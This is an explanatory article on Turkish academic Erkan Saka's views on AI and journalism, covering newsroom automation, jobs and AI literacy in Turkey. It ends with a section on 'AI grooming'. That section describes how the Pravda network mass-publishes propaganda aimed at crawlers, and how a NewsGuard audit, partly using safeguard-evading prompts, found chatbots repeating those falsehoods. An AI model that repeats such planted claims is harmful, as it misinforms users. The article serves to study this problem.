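# Erkan Saka on generative AI, ChatGPT and the future of journalism

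## Erkan Saka and his record on AI and journalism

Erkan Saka is a Turkish anthropologist of digital culture and a professor at Istanbul Bilgi University. He studies disinformation, political trolling, citizen journalism and the algorithms that select what people see online. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) to journalists, students, municipal audiences and television viewers, mostly in Turkey. He often discusses how much of a journalist's work software can take over, and what happens to public knowledge when people put their questions to AI systems instead of reading the news. He has set out his views in blog posts, lecture notes, interviews and a few academic chapters.

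### From fieldwork to AI

Saka came to the media through the social sciences. His *CV* (2019) lists a BA and an MA in sociology from Boğaziçi University in Istanbul and a doctorate in anthropology from Rice University in Houston, where he studied from 2001 to 2009. His blog, Erkan's Field Diary, grew out of the doctorate. In *Erkan’s Field Diary is 20 years old!* (2024), Saka recalled that he went back to Istanbul for fieldwork in 2004, and that the anthropologist Chris Kelty recommended blogging as a research tool and set up the first site for him. He kept blogging after defending his thesis. For a long time the site was mostly a news roundup, which many foreign readers used as a source in English. He now regards that as a "big mistake" and has gone back to more personal posts.

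The blog holds most of what Saka has published on AI. In November 2026, the category list on its *Yapay Zekâ Archives*, the page for posts tagged "artificial intelligence", showed 514 posts under "Journalism" and 1,584 under "Cyberculture". These counts can overstate how much he wrote himself, because they include the roundup years, when he was passing on other people's news. According to *Erkan Saka*, his author profile on the international citizen-media site Global Voices, he also presented SosyalKafa, a television show on new media cultures, for three seasons and helped to run a training programme in citizen journalism.

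AI is a recent addition to his research. The selected publications on his Istanbul Bilgi University staff page, *Erkan Saka*, run from 2006 to 2022 and include a 2019 book on citizen journalism, trolling and fake news in Turkey. The one closest to AI is a 2020 encyclopedia entry on big data and gender-biased algorithms. When his chapter in a handbook on anthropology and AI came out in 2026, Saka called it the first substantive publication "in my new research field". His authority on AI in newsrooms therefore comes mainly from two decades of studying and practising online media, and from an interview study by one of his students.

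The Center for Advanced Studies at LMU Munich, which hosted Saka as a visiting fellow, lists "critical algorithm and AI studies" among his current topics. Its profile, *Prof. Dr. Erkan Saka*, also mentions an AI literacy project that he directed and Google Türkiye funded. The funding is relevant because Saka often recommends AI literacy, the ability to understand, use and judge AI systems and their effects on society, as a remedy. It has not stopped him from discussing Google. He tagged the post on his November 2026 talk with the names of two Google search features that answer users directly, and with "enshittification", the writer Cory Doctorow's word for the way online platforms get worse for their users.

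On 21 May 2026, a presidential decree revoked the operating licence of Saka's university, where he had been for 22 years. Saka noted on his blog, in a post listed with *Thoughts on Academia*, that the decision affected more than 900 academics and around 20,000 students. A second decree repealed the first and ended what he called a "three-day ordeal" in a post listed with *A personal witnessing of judicial cruelty/ ordeals in Türkiye*.

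### Generative AI, large language models and automated journalism

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. One example is *The most terrifying face of “The Dark Cough” emerges*, a sample news story for teaching from the journalism training organisation NewsLabTurkey. Its makers generated the story with ChatGPT and a set of image and video tools.

A large language model is the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a passage from the fragments before it. After each wrong guess, they slightly adjust the model's internal numbers to make the right fragment more likely next time. Further training on sample answers and ratings of its output makes it useful for answering questions. It writes a reply one fragment at a time. This basic procedure doesn't check the reply against the world,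 so a model can state a falsehood in the same tone as a fact. Many products now add a web search, which helps, but the model can still misread what it finds or find something false.

Anadolu, Turkey's state-run news agency, chose to try to build its own AI model rather than use one from a technology company. In Anadolu's *Anadolu to Unveil New AI App to Transform News Reporting*, chief executive Serdar Karagöz promises a "language-based AI algorithm and app", which the agency was developing with T3, a Turkish technology foundation.

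Automated journalism, the use of software to produce or process news with little human work on each item, is older than generative AI and ChatGPT. Özkurt Azimli (2022), in *The Use of Automated Journalism in The Turkish Media*, a master's thesis that Saka supervised, uses the media scholars Tal Montal and Zvi Reich's description of the steps. The software finds relevant data, cleans and sorts them, picks out the key facts by comparing and ranking them, and organises the result. In many systems, it does the last step by filling in sentences that a person wrote beforehand. A well-known example is The Washington Post's Heliograf, which turned sports and election results into short reports. Özkurt Azimli finds the common name "robot journalism" misleading because no physical robot is involved.

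Software that fills in prepared sentences from a table of results makes few factual errors if the table is right, but it can write only the kinds of story that someone has planned for. A language model can write almost anything, but it can also make things up. This difference matters for Saka's evidence because his university approved the thesis four months before ChatGPT came out. The journalists in it were judging a technology that most of them had never used and that was about to change.

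### The record since 2022

His main contributions on AI and the media, in order of date, are these:

- On 26 July 2022 Istanbul Bilgi University approved Özkurt Azimli's thesis, for which she had interviewed people working in Turkish media.
- In autumn 2023 he and a colleague ran a workshop on AI's impact on media at a press camp in Seferihisar, where they represented the "AI lobbies", as Saka joked in *In Seferihisar, attended a 4-day Press Camp* (2023).
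- On 3 November 2023 he and Suncem Koçer of Koç University chaired a round table at Istanbul University on AI in fact-checking, the work of testing published claims and reporting whether they are true.
- In October 2024 he answered questions on the news channel Habertürk, of which Saka, in *My Sunday morning appearance at Habertürk TV on AI*, posted an English summary.
- At about the same time he spoke at Fatih Municipality in Istanbul on how AI changes individuals and on AI literacy, a talk that takes up one sentence in Saka's *A municipality talk, a Youtube video appearance*.
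- In November 2024 he announced a chapter with Özkurt Azimli on Turkish newsrooms just before generative AI, in Saka's *A book chapter I co-authored* (2024).
- In March 2025 he posted his answers to three researchers who were studying AI in communication teaching, and in these, under the title *I am quoted in this article* (2025), he recalls using ChatGPT as soon as it came out.
- In November 2025 he warned of "AI grooming", his term for publishing falsehoods so that AI systems pick them up and repeat them, at a panel of the EU-funded project RESAID, which he wrote up in *My talk at the RESAID event* (2025).
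- In December 2025 he taught a session for journalists at Anadolu on AI in their profession, as Saka reported in *Another busy week left behind* (2025).
- On 31 January 2026 he led a class on the use of AI at work and in content production for the association Yenibirlider, the subject of Saka's *Applied Artificial Intelligence Literacy Session with Prof. Erkan Saka* (2026).
- On 25 April 2026 he took questions on AI and the "common information environment" in Cyprus, which he reported in *My talk at the Artificial Intelligence, Manipulation, and Media Literacy Summit* (2026).
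- On 28 April 2026 he gave a keynote at Istanbul Aydın University, and published an edited version as *Whose Truth Gets Optimized?*.
- On 9 May 2026 he argued in another keynote, at his own university, that no machine is neutral, and posted the text in *My new keynote speech*.
- On 13 May 2026 he spoke in the Istanbul district of Zeytinburnu about technology and culture, including the need for a Turkish language model, a talk he documented in *On Digital Culture* (2026).
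- On 16 May 2026 he taught a workshop on AI tools in Adana, which he described in *My Workshop in Adana for Journalists* (2026).
- In mid-2026 his handbook chapter appeared, an ethnographic study of how people on the periphery of the AI industry adapt the technology to local conditions.
- On 23 July 2026 he gave a paper on "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a country's own control, to European anthropologists in Poznań.
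- On 14 November 2026 he spoke at TEDxAtakum in Samsun under the title *Gerçeği Kim Yazıyor?* ("Who Writes the Truth?"), about AI-generated answers and shared reality, the common stock of news and facts that people know, argue over and contest together.

He has taught working journalists on at least three of these occasions, for hosts as different as state-owned Anadolu and TGS, the journalists' union. TGS organised the Adana workshop, where its secretary general and lawyer also spoke. Participants covered uses of AI in research, writing, summarising, verification, images and digital safety, and then the risks involving accuracy, sources, copyright, privacy and responsibility for what a newsroom publishes. In his account of the day, Saka calls AI a "supporting tool" and says the point was not to replace anyone.

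That is a sensible thing to teach, but conditions in Turkish newsrooms push journalists to use the tools differently. *Üretken güvencesizlik* ("Generative precarity"; Atasever, 2026) draws on three years of reporting that gathered the views of more than 100 journalists in Turkey. Under pressure to produce more stories, they often resort to AI even when they do not trust it. A workshop can improve their judgement, but they also need time to use it, which a workshop cannot give them.

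### What he said on Habertürk

The Habertürk interview of October 2024 is Saka's broadest statement on work in this record, and also one of the hardest to interpret. He posted it as twelve short entries by Merlin, an AI tool that summarises videos. According to these entries, he expects AI to be effective in basic, entry-level jobs. In the summary, AI may also replace "technical jobs such as journalism", but humans remain necessary "to translate into news language".

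Saka meant either that journalism as a whole was among the technical jobs at risk, or that software could take over the technical tasks within journalism while people kept the rest. The second reading fits better with what he wrote about Adana a year and a half later. On either reading, the summary's reason for keeping people is weak, because turning facts into news prose was already among the things ChatGPT did best in 2024. The need to find facts that nobody has yet written down, or to decide whether a source is lying, would have been a stronger reason.

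The entry on critical thinking has a similar flaw. According to the entry, AI "needs to guide rather than transmit information", which suggests that Saka wanted these systems to help people reason and not just give them finished answers. But Merlin's short and long versions of the summary differ. In the short version, AI itself should encourage synthesis and critical thinking, while the long version doesn't specify who should, so it could also be a teacher. That difference matters for a professor who trains journalists.

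Saka argued that technology alone cannot defeat disinformation and that people and machines have to keep working together. He opposed blocking digital platforms, because bans hurt ordinary users and push them towards unsafe routes while criminals find alternatives. He preferred measures that target the criminals. He also warned viewers to think twice before sharing private information.

### How close the sources come to his own words

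Many of these talks were in Turkish and survive as English notes, so translation puts some distance between the reader and what Saka said, and AI tools add more. The Zeytinburnu talk is a rare chance to check Merlin's accuracy, because Saka posted its summary together with a translated news report that quotes him directly. Both say that Turkey needs heavy institutional investment in language models, though the summary omits his remark that Europe is not producing an especially ambitious model either. They differ on social media. In the news report, Saka says that convincing and original accounts are overtaking those with large followings, while the summary makes the different claim that audiences prefer authentic influencers to "traditional accounts". Merlin's entries on Habertürk therefore probably have the right topics, but their wording is not a reliable guide to what he said.

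Saka has used Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, for other texts. He labelled the keynote of 9 May 2026 "Formatted by using Claude.ai". He also had Claude format his answers from Cyprus, and warned readers that the result lacks the anecdotes. One of those answers includes the claim that language models favour Western accounts of disputed history through "normalization by data weight, not by argument". The idea is very likely his, since he chose to publish it under his name, but it is unclear whether he coined the phrase. Such texts are good evidence of positions he is willing to endorse but weak evidence of his tone, emphasis and hesitations, which matter a good deal in judging how worried he is.

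"I am so fed up with doomy statements from the AI leaders," Saka wrote in a late summer 2026 post, in which he treats talk of catastrophe as a form of hype. Outside sources confirm some events in his record. Ibn Haldun University's *AA Academy’s Digital Journalism Training Begins with Assoc. Prof. Mehmet Karanfiloğlu’s Lecture* independently dates the start of the Anadolu course to 2 December 2025.

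Özkurt Azimli wrote the thesis, and Saka shares responsibility only for the chapter that came out of it. The journalists in both works express their own views, and some are far gloomier about their profession than Saka is. On his blog, several of the posts under *ChatGPT Archives* summarise other people's videos, including one titled "OpenAI is Suddenly in Trouble", with "Key Insights by Merlin AI". Saka thought the video worth passing on, but readers can infer little else from the post about his opinion of OpenAI.

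## Automation, jobs and skills in Turkish newsrooms

### What journalists expected in 2022

In her thesis, Özkurt Azimli investigated whether Turkish newsrooms were using automated journalism and whether their staff supported it. She guessed that common practices in Turkish media would hold the technology back, and that fear for their jobs would prejudice some journalists against it. She contacted more than 200 journalists by work email, Twitter and LinkedIn. More than 20 replied that they knew nothing about the subject, and more than ten referred her to their IT department or to colleagues in search engine optimisation (SEO), writing and arranging pages so that Google ranks them high. She also contacted over 100 SEO specialists, content managers and editors, and ten replied. She interviewed 21 people in detail, by video call, email, message or voice recording.

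She asked the interviewees eight questions, any of which they could skip. She asked whether software would be able to do journalism, which programs already wrote or researched articles, and whether such programs could help with routine work such as processing data. She also asked what qualities a journalist needs, whether software-written articles comply with journalistic ethics, and who is legally responsible for them. The last two questions were which branches of journalism suit such programs and what precautions a newsroom should take, including editing before publication.

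Most interviewees knew of no automated journalism in Turkey. Some said that Turkish companies had started using it but gave no details, and some thought it might take twenty years to become common there. Many divided their profession into desk work and field work. They thought software could write up finance, sport and weather, transcribe recordings and search archives, but would fail in the field because it has no empathy, curiosity or conscience. Opinions on jobs varied more. One interviewee expected only "media moguls" to benefit. Another hoped that cheaper production would pay for stories that nobody had the resources to cover. A third said software could replace journalists who already worked like robots, by copying and pasting. Others complained that much of Turkish journalism consisted of passing on agency copy.

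One man had tried machine learning on an article and found the result no different from his own writing. He also mentioned GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. His experiment was a better guide in mid-2022 to the next four years than most of the general opinions in the thesis.

A sample like this is useful for collecting arguments but not for estimating how common a view or practice is. Fewer than one in ten of the people Özkurt Azimli approached took part, and they were volunteers. They included a screenwriter, a former journalist and a journalism lecturer. Her finding that automation was uncommon is probably right, but it comes largely from people who said they knew little about it, and the sample lacks the IT departments that might have known more. She recommends observation inside newsrooms as the next step. She also suggests that the many refusals and unanswered messages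 may reflect a lack of interest, though they may equally reflect busy people ignoring strangers. The referrals to IT are more informative, since they came from journalists who did not consider automation part of their job.

### Ownership, money and data

Özkurt Azimli's interviewees often turned from the technology to the state of Turkish media: unemployment, political pressure, lack of money, and despair about the profession's future. She cites a 2021 count by the Media Ownership Monitor project, which found that business groups with interests in fields such as construction, energy and mining owned more than two thirds of Turkey's 40 leading outlets. Ertuna (2025), in *Türkiye’de Farklı Medya Kuruluşlarında Gazetecilerin Yapay Zekâ ile İlişkisi* ("Journalists' relationship with AI in different media organisations in Turkey"), describes how this happened. In 2007 a state fund seized the Sabah-ATV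 group and passed it to owners close to the government. In 2009 the Doğan Group received a heavy tax fine, and it later handed its media to the Demirören group. Ertuna quotes one estimate that the government now controls about 90 per cent of the media.

Ownership largely determines which newsrooms can afford automation. The coordinator of an independent news site told Ertuna that a software developer in Turkey costs as much as eight to ten editors. A large pro-government group, by contrast, has its own AI unit, trains its editors, and has built an assistant that proposes five headlines and five introductions for every agency story. An opposition newspaper could not spare anyone to choose which of the about 600,000 stories in its archive were worth training a model on. Small outlets therefore mostly use ready-made products. Even so, Çoban finds in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Turkey’s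 Alternative News Media* that AI tools let independent journalists make up for some of what they lack, though the journalists' AI literacy is uneven.

Poor access to data is the other obstacle. Software that fills in sentence templates needs clean tables of figures, and interviewees in the thesis said that free and transparent public data was hard to get in Turkey. A journalist at Gazete Pencere pointed out that a program can search only what is online, which excludes many records of public institutions and private companies. Language models have reduced the need for clean tables, but they can't access those records either.

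### The 2024 chapter and the case for retraining

Azimli and Saka (2024), in *Automated Journalism in Turkish Media before the Rise of Generative AI*, combined the thesis material with follow-up interviews and field notes from an AI literacy project. They conclude that automated journalism was uncommon before ChatGPT, and that most of the journalists in the original research knew little about it, were pessimistic about it, or both. They also report that many journalists were eager to use generative AI despite their anxieties. This change in attitude is plausible, since older systems needed a budget and programmers, whereas anyone could open ChatGPT in a browser.

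The chapter has two abstracts. In the publisher's version, Azimli and Saka call for retraining, in journalism and other industries, to prevent mass unemployment and help people into the new jobs that automation creates. The version Saka posted on his blog mentions neither retraining nor unemployment. It describes automated tools as "gradually being integrated" into newsrooms and stresses human oversight and local constraints such as an unstable currency. The publisher's version describes automation as "not common", which is closer to the interviews' account of how far it had gone by 2022. The blog version attributes the doubts about AI's judgement, creativity and emotional intelligence to the journalists, so these are not research findings about what software can do.

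The combined argument of the two abstracts is that software can do routine work but judgement, creativity and emotional understanding remain human, so journalists should learn new skills and keep people in charge of what newsrooms publish.

In her thesis, Özkurt Azimli bases the case for retraining on international forecasts, including a 2020 report by the Turkish office of the consultancy McKinsey, which estimated that automation could eliminate 7.6 million jobs in Turkey and create 8.9 million. The World Economic Forum forecast in the same year that 85 million jobs might disappear worldwide by 2025 and 97 million appear. These forecasts cover whole economies, not journalism specifically, and predate ChatGPT. She also cites a less encouraging study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that each additional robot in the United States between 1990 and 2007 eliminated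 about seven jobs. Even if the total number of jobs grows, a dismissed news editor may not get one of the new ones.

### Routine work

According to JournalismAI's *From fine-tuning to smart prompting*, three reporters and two editors at ANKA, one of Turkey's four news agencies, were spending their entire eight-hour shifts turning municipal press releases into news drafts. Narin Diri, who covers diplomacy for the agency, took a JournalismAI course and set up a workflow in ChatGPT's Projects feature, which keeps instructions and background material from one session to the next. Reporters now use a set of prompts, which they adjust daily, to turn the press releases into drafts in ANKA's style.

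So the first step holds, and for more kinds of work than the match results and stock prices the 2022 interviewees had in mind. Press releases vary widely in form, and a system of prepared sentences would have handled them poorly.

JournalismAI gives no figure for the time saved. The online news manager of a critical national newspaper told Ertuna that tidying up a regional correspondent's copy used to take an editor almost half an hour and now takes about five minutes. As a rough estimate, if ANKA saved the same proportion of time, its 40 hours of daily work on press releases would fall to about seven, freeing the equivalent of four full-time jobs.

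AI tools are now common in Turkish newsrooms. In May and June 2025 Ertuna surveyed 50 journalists, reached through personal contacts and closed WhatsApp groups, and then interviewed seven managers from six organisations. Of the 50 journalists, 39 said their organisations used AI tools, mostly for translation, transcription, research and images, and 17 personally used them to write news. Of the 48 who answered a question about workload, 40 said theirs had gone down. Most respondents worked for alternative outlets, so the survey may not represent the big pro-government newsrooms. Managers from those newsrooms described much more organised use of AI in their interviews.

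AI prepares the content in every category, from crime to politics, on the Turkish site Dipnot.tv. *Geleneksel Haber Yazma Açısından … Dipnot.tv’nin İncelenmesi* compares the site's output with traditional news writing.

The amount of AI-written text that reaches readers is harder to establish. In *From Perceptions to Evidence*, Ozdemir (2026) took 1,800 articles that three leading Turkish newspapers had published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had ChatGPT rewrite each one. Ozdemir then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the rewrites, and it was right about 98 per cent of the time on 360 test articles. When Ozdemir ran it on more than 3,500 articles from 2023 to 2026, it marked about 2.5 per cent as rewritten or revised by AI, with no clear trend.

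That number is weak evidence because it is so close to the classifier's error rate. A program that is wrong about two times in a hundred could flag nearly as many articles even if people had written all of them. It could also miss many AI-written articles, because it was trained on text from one version of ChatGPT following one set of instructions, and text from another model, or text that an editor has reworked, may look different. Ozdemir acknowledges that nobody knows the true origin of the later articles. A low figure also doesn't contradict Ertuna's survey, because a journalist who has ChatGPT write one short item a month counts as a user in the survey but barely affects a count of articles.

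### What remains human

The journalists of 2022 put emotion high on their list of things software could not manage, and some journalists still do. Journo's *Turkey* covers whether five journalists fear for their jobs. One of them, Derya Doğan of the newspaper Nefes, takes roughly the view that journalism is a matter of conscience, and argues that mechanical sentences can't make readers angry or stir their consciences.

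ANKA's experience casts doubt on this view. Diri had assumed that she would need to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the agency's own texts, before it could write in ANKA's style, but her instructors showed her that careful written instructions were enough. The software needed no feelings to produce the house style, and if a plain style is so easy, there is little reason to think that a moving one is out of reach. The distinction between desk work and field reporting has held up better. Hikmet Adal, an editor at the news site bianet, told Journo that AI can easily pull stories from agencies but cannot follow a protest, watch a court hearing or talk to the families of workers who died in accidents.

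Judgement is also harder to automate than style. A model can turn a municipality's press release about itself into a fluent news story in seconds, but the story will be as flattering as the original unless someone asks what the mayor's office left out. This is a weaker reason to keep existing jobs than it may seem, because five people who spent whole shifts reworking such releases can't have had much time to ask. Their judgement was valuable mainly for other work they might have been given.

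This is probably why journalists see desk jobs as the most vulnerable. Ceren Bâlâ Teke of the site T24 and Hülya Çetinkaya of the local outlet Gündem Fethiye both told Journo that the concern is mainly about editors. Teke thought people might be discussing the danger in four or five years. Two of the five journalists interviewed, Adal and Merve Tur of Evrensel, say political and economic pressures worry them more than AI. Adal also admits that he is worried about losing his job to AI, although the article's headline is that pressure and crisis frighten Turkish journalists and AI doesn't. About a third of the journalists in Ertuna's larger sample expected AI to take over all or part of their job, while most expected to keep theirs.

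### Retraining and oversight

Retraining worked at ANKA in the sense that one journalist learned something useful and her colleagues took it up. Before the course, staff had used AI almost in secret, and older colleagues had distrusted the drafts. Now, Diri says, nobody is ashamed of using it. This success story comes from the organisation that ran the course, with support from the Google News Initiative. In *Yapay zekânın gazetecilik pratiklerine etkisi*, a study of news agency staff in Turkey, Koçak (2026) also found active use of AI, but journalists were still cautious about its accuracy, ethics and effect on employment.

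The pro-government group in Ertuna's study is the hardest case for the retraining argument. Its SEO team had shrunk from ten editors to six. The company retrained the other four as video editors and graphic designers who work with AI tools, as Azimli and Saka recommend, and all four kept a job. But the manager who described this expected the team to shrink to three the following year, and he wondered whether the company would still need four video editors. A new skill protects an employee only while the employer needs it, and AI is moving into video and graphics too.

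Journalists may also lose old skills as they acquire new ones. Serdar Karagöz of Anadolu said that journalists had become faster but that research showed some of their skills declining. He was promoting his agency's own AI app at the time, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem. The problem may be worst for beginners. Rewriting press releases is dull, but it is one way to learn what a news story needs, and Saka expects AI to be effective in entry-level jobs. One independent site in Ertuna's study avoids this problem by asking trainees for story ideas from their first or second day.

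Human oversight, the other half of the recommendation, costs money. The coordinator who could not afford a developer thought he would also need an experienced editor to check the system's output, and that one person might manage 15 or 20 items a day, or 50 at most. Some publishers seem to go without this check. Another manager told Ertuna that important high-traffic sites run agency copy through AI bots and publish it away from the front page with no editorial filter. None of the seven managers described written rules on AI. Of the 48 journalists, 19 said their newsroom had no policy on the ethical use of AI, and another 15 said that if one existed, they had not been told about it.

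Ozdemir describes an error that a Turkish newspaper printed in January 2026. Its line-up for Fenerbahçe's football match against Aston Villa included players who had already left the club. When Ozdemir asked ChatGPT for a Fenerbahçe line-up, it produced almost the same outdated names. This doesn't prove that the newspaper got its list from ChatGPT. Any sports editor who read the page would have caught the mistake.

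### Who gets the time saved

ANKA hoped that less routine work would mean more original reporting. One reporter argued with an editor, asking why they were still losing time on "robot work" when she could be pursuing an exclusive. The case shows that better use of the time is possible, but JournalismAI does not report how many exclusives followed or whether all five members of staff still work there.

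Atasever, who drew on 30 long interviews and a survey of 72 journalists, describes a local outlet where a publishing quota takes up the time of a team of four or five. To qualify for public advertising, the outlet has to publish at least 40 original stories a day, or eight to ten per person. "Mert", a young journalist there, had set out to do rights-based local reporting. He tried using a model trained on the outlet's own style to produce SEO stories, and added a note saying that AI had written them. The note, not the use of AI, was judged to break the regulations, and the stories did not count towards the quota.

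Under rules like these, journalists learn to use AI without saying so. They spend the time it saves on producing more stories, because the outlet's income depends on how many it publishes. The pro-government group used the savings to reduce its team. An experienced journalist in Ertuna's survey expected both effects to spread, since so many Turkish publishers want the widest reach at the lowest cost, and predicted unemployment, junk content and false news. Ertuna's conclusion is more mixed: he found that outlets that rely on exclusive, public-interest reporting are more resistant to these risks, and he expects job losses to come first at pro-government and sensationalist outlets.

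Azimli and Saka's advice is sound but limited, because it is addressed mostly to journalists, who don't decide what happens to the time they save. That depends more on owners and advertising rules. A well-trained journalist at Mert's outlet would still have to help produce 40 stories a day.

### Saka's own classroom

For *Integrating GenAI into communication education for 'generation prompt'*, Şenyüz, Özgen and Oğuzcan (2025) interviewed 15 academics in Istanbul, Ankara and Izmir, including Saka, about generative AI in communication faculties. The paper reports that, as a group, these academics, who prepare students for media jobs, wanted to move from teaching knowledge to teaching skills and expected media employment to fall significantly.

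Saka says that the day after he first used ChatGPT, he told a class they could do their homework with it, and was surprised when they began immediately. He uses it for drafting marking criteria and for the parts of a syllabus that he thinks only inspectors read, such as learning objectives. He also pays for AI tools out of his salary because the free versions are not always available. Students and freelance journalists have less money to pay for the same tools.

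His exercises are mostly about finding where the tools go wrong. For one exam, he had an AI system draw the "public sphere" of the Enlightenment, the world of open debate among citizens, and printed the picture on the exam paper. Students had to analyse who was in it and who was missing, and explain, for example, why there were no women. In another assignment, they tried to find prompts that would make an image generator draw their campus properly after it had failed to do so.

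He also has students build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. One student made a bot to judge whether things are halal (permitted in Islam) or haram (forbidden). According to Saka, its material was all medieval and Sunni, and it could not answer when he asked about blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin. When he asked what would happen if he were not a Sunni Muslim, it replied "God forbid". Seeing a bot fail in this way teaches students something about sources that they can use as journalists even if the tools change. The exercise also comes closer than a course in writing prompts to the judgement that Azimli and Saka want people to keep.

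Saka opposes the AI detector from Turnitin, a company best known for its plagiarism-checking software. He worries that it will mark students' own writing as AI-written, which he thinks could demotivate students and researchers. The two per cent error rate of Ozdemir's newspaper classifier makes an estimate about the press less precise, but the same rate in a course with 100 honest students could mean two false accusations. Without a detector, teachers are less able to check whether students did their own homework, and Saka had told his students that ChatGPT could do theirs. Teachers can avoid this problem with an exam question about a printed picture, provided that students answer it in the room.

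## Fact-checking and the manipulation of AI models

The student's halal bot failed because of what somebody had put into it. Saka now fears that governments and other groups can deliberately do something similar to widely used chatbots. In 2023 he chaired a discussion of how AI could help fact-checkers, but in November 2026 he told an audience in Samsun that fact-checking "arrives too late".

### The round table of November 2023

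Saka and Suncem Koçer's round table at Istanbul University lasted about three hours and brought together academics, NewsLabTurkey, Wikimedia Türkiye and the Turkish fact-checking organisations Teyit, Doğruluk Payı, Malumatfuruş and Doğrula. In *Yapay Zeka ve Doğrulama* ("Artificial intelligence and fact-checking"), Koçer (2024) quotes several participants at length but reports only one remark by Saka, paraphrasing him as saying that the information war is also a war over building data.

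That sounds like an early version of his later argument. But it was Ahmet Alphan Sabancı of NewsLabTurkey who explained the mechanism, pointing out that AI tools take in and repeat whatever kind of data is most plentiful.

The fact-checkers were fairly calm about AI. Esra Özgür of Teyit said that during the 2023 earthquake and election the most common falsehoods were still pictures from another time or place presented out of context. Deepfakes, realistic fake video or audio made with AI, were a smaller problem, though her colleague Emre Saklıca expected them to spread. Koray Kaplıca of Doğruluk Payı said tools for detecting AI-made disinformation were developing slowly.

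They were more hopeful about using AI to sort claims. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the MediaWise programme at the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation, said that AI was good at turning PDFs into structured data and labelling claims by subject. Teyit had already built a similar tool for the 2023 election. Its Demeç Kontrolü ("Statement Check") system picked out sentences in a politician's speech that could be verified or that contained promises. Teyit's staff could then check whether the politician had kept the promises.

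The participants wanted a journalist and an editor involved at the beginning, middle and end of any such process. One reason was that claim-detection software may detect only the claims that affect a country's majority, and a person who knows the country can spot what the software misses.

Saka directed the AI literacy project behind the event, and Google Türkiye funded it. Koçer's recommendations take regulation seriously but give priority to literacy, a conclusion that suits a technology company. Some guests were critical of the industry, however. Özgür complained that big technology companies offered the same money everywhere and had little interest in what worked in Turkey, and Ekrem Söyler of Malumatfuruş wanted a legal duty to label or watermark AI content.

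### From suspicious posts to AI grooming

In April 2025 Saka was still recommending ways to deal with individual pieces of content. According to *A summary of my interview at NTV* (Saka, 2025), he advised viewers to pause before sharing anything questionable and wanted platforms to label content, use digital watermarks and slow the spread of dubious messages. All of these measures apply after a falsehood exists and before a particular person believes it or passes it on.

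In his RESAID talk that November, "Information Disorders in the Age of AI and Algorithms", Saka argued that algorithms had replaced editors as gatekeepers and that they prioritized engagement over accuracy. He said platforms could not moderate billions of posts a day, especially in languages other than English, because software misreads irony, slang and local context. He also discussed AI grooming. He still thought fact-checkers could adapt to the speed and scale of the problem, and he called for more transparent algorithms, wider AI literacy and independent research into platform data.

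He gave the argument its fullest form a year later in his TEDxAtakum talk, which Saka (2026), in *Who Writes the Truth?*, summarises. It has five steps:

1. AI models learn from what people publish.
2. Manipulators can fake that published material on a large scale.
3. A Moscow-based network called Pravda does this, and aims at crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI developers, more than at human readers.
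4. Chatbots repeat the network's falsehoods to their users.
5. Correcting a falsehood after publication therefore comes too late, because it is already part of the answer.

Saka writes, "I call this AI grooming," but the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, had already warned of "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) in February 2025. Saka's main source for the Pravda network, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), credits the nonprofit with the term. It is an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

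The evidence for the second and third steps is good. NewsGuard counted 150 Pravda sites aimed at 49 countries. They only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project estimated that they published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of the English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, also found deliberate search engine optimisation, which matters because a site with few readers may simply be unsuccessful.

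Leaked plans from another Russian organisation make the motive clearer. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) ("Russia is mass-producing propaganda and fake-news sites to manipulate AI") reports on 73 internal documents of the Social Design Agency, a contractor under Western sanctions, which Bloomberg obtained. The documents describe imitation Wikipedias, news outlets and think tanks meant to influence search engines and chatbots. The plan for Germany alone called for about 200,000 web pages. At least three of the imitation Wikipedias went online before their hosting company blocked them.

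### One false claim

In early 2025 Pravda sites published false stories saying that President Zelensky had blocked Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, in Ukraine, where the app had never been available. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Zelensky had banned it, six repeated the story as fact. One answered that the ban was reportedly a response to posts critical of him, and cited three articles from a single Pravda site.

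So far the case follows Saka's argument closely, but what happened next doesn't fit his fifth step. In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). None of the answers linked to a Pravda site, according to the paper's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. In November, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot called the story false and linked to fact-checkers.

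By then the companies had had months to change their products, so fact-checkers can't take all the credit. Alyukov and colleagues also asked a more neutral question than NewsGuard did. Still, the links show that corrections published after the falsehood were reaching people who asked about it.

### What NewsGuard measured

NewsGuard tested 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each one to the ten chatbots in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, about 34 per cent repeated the falsehood, 48 per cent refuted it and 18 per cent did neither. Seven of the eight chatbots that cite sources cited Pravda articles.

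Saka reports the seven chatbots and the one-third figure correctly, but the one-third figure does not measure an ordinary user's risk. Two of the three kinds of prompt pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood, and NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation when it repeated the claim with only a caution. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of prompts.

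The links are also less common than "seven out of ten" suggests. Only 56 answers linked to Pravda stories, and some of those refuted the claim. About 151 answers repeated a falsehood, so at least 95 repeated one without linking to the network. Some of these came from the chatbots that never cite sources. Others may have drawn on different sites with the same story, or accepted the premise of a loaded question. NewsGuard established that chatbots repeat claims that appear on Pravda sites, but for most of the answers that repeated a falsehood, nobody knows where the chatbot got the claim.

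### Training or live search

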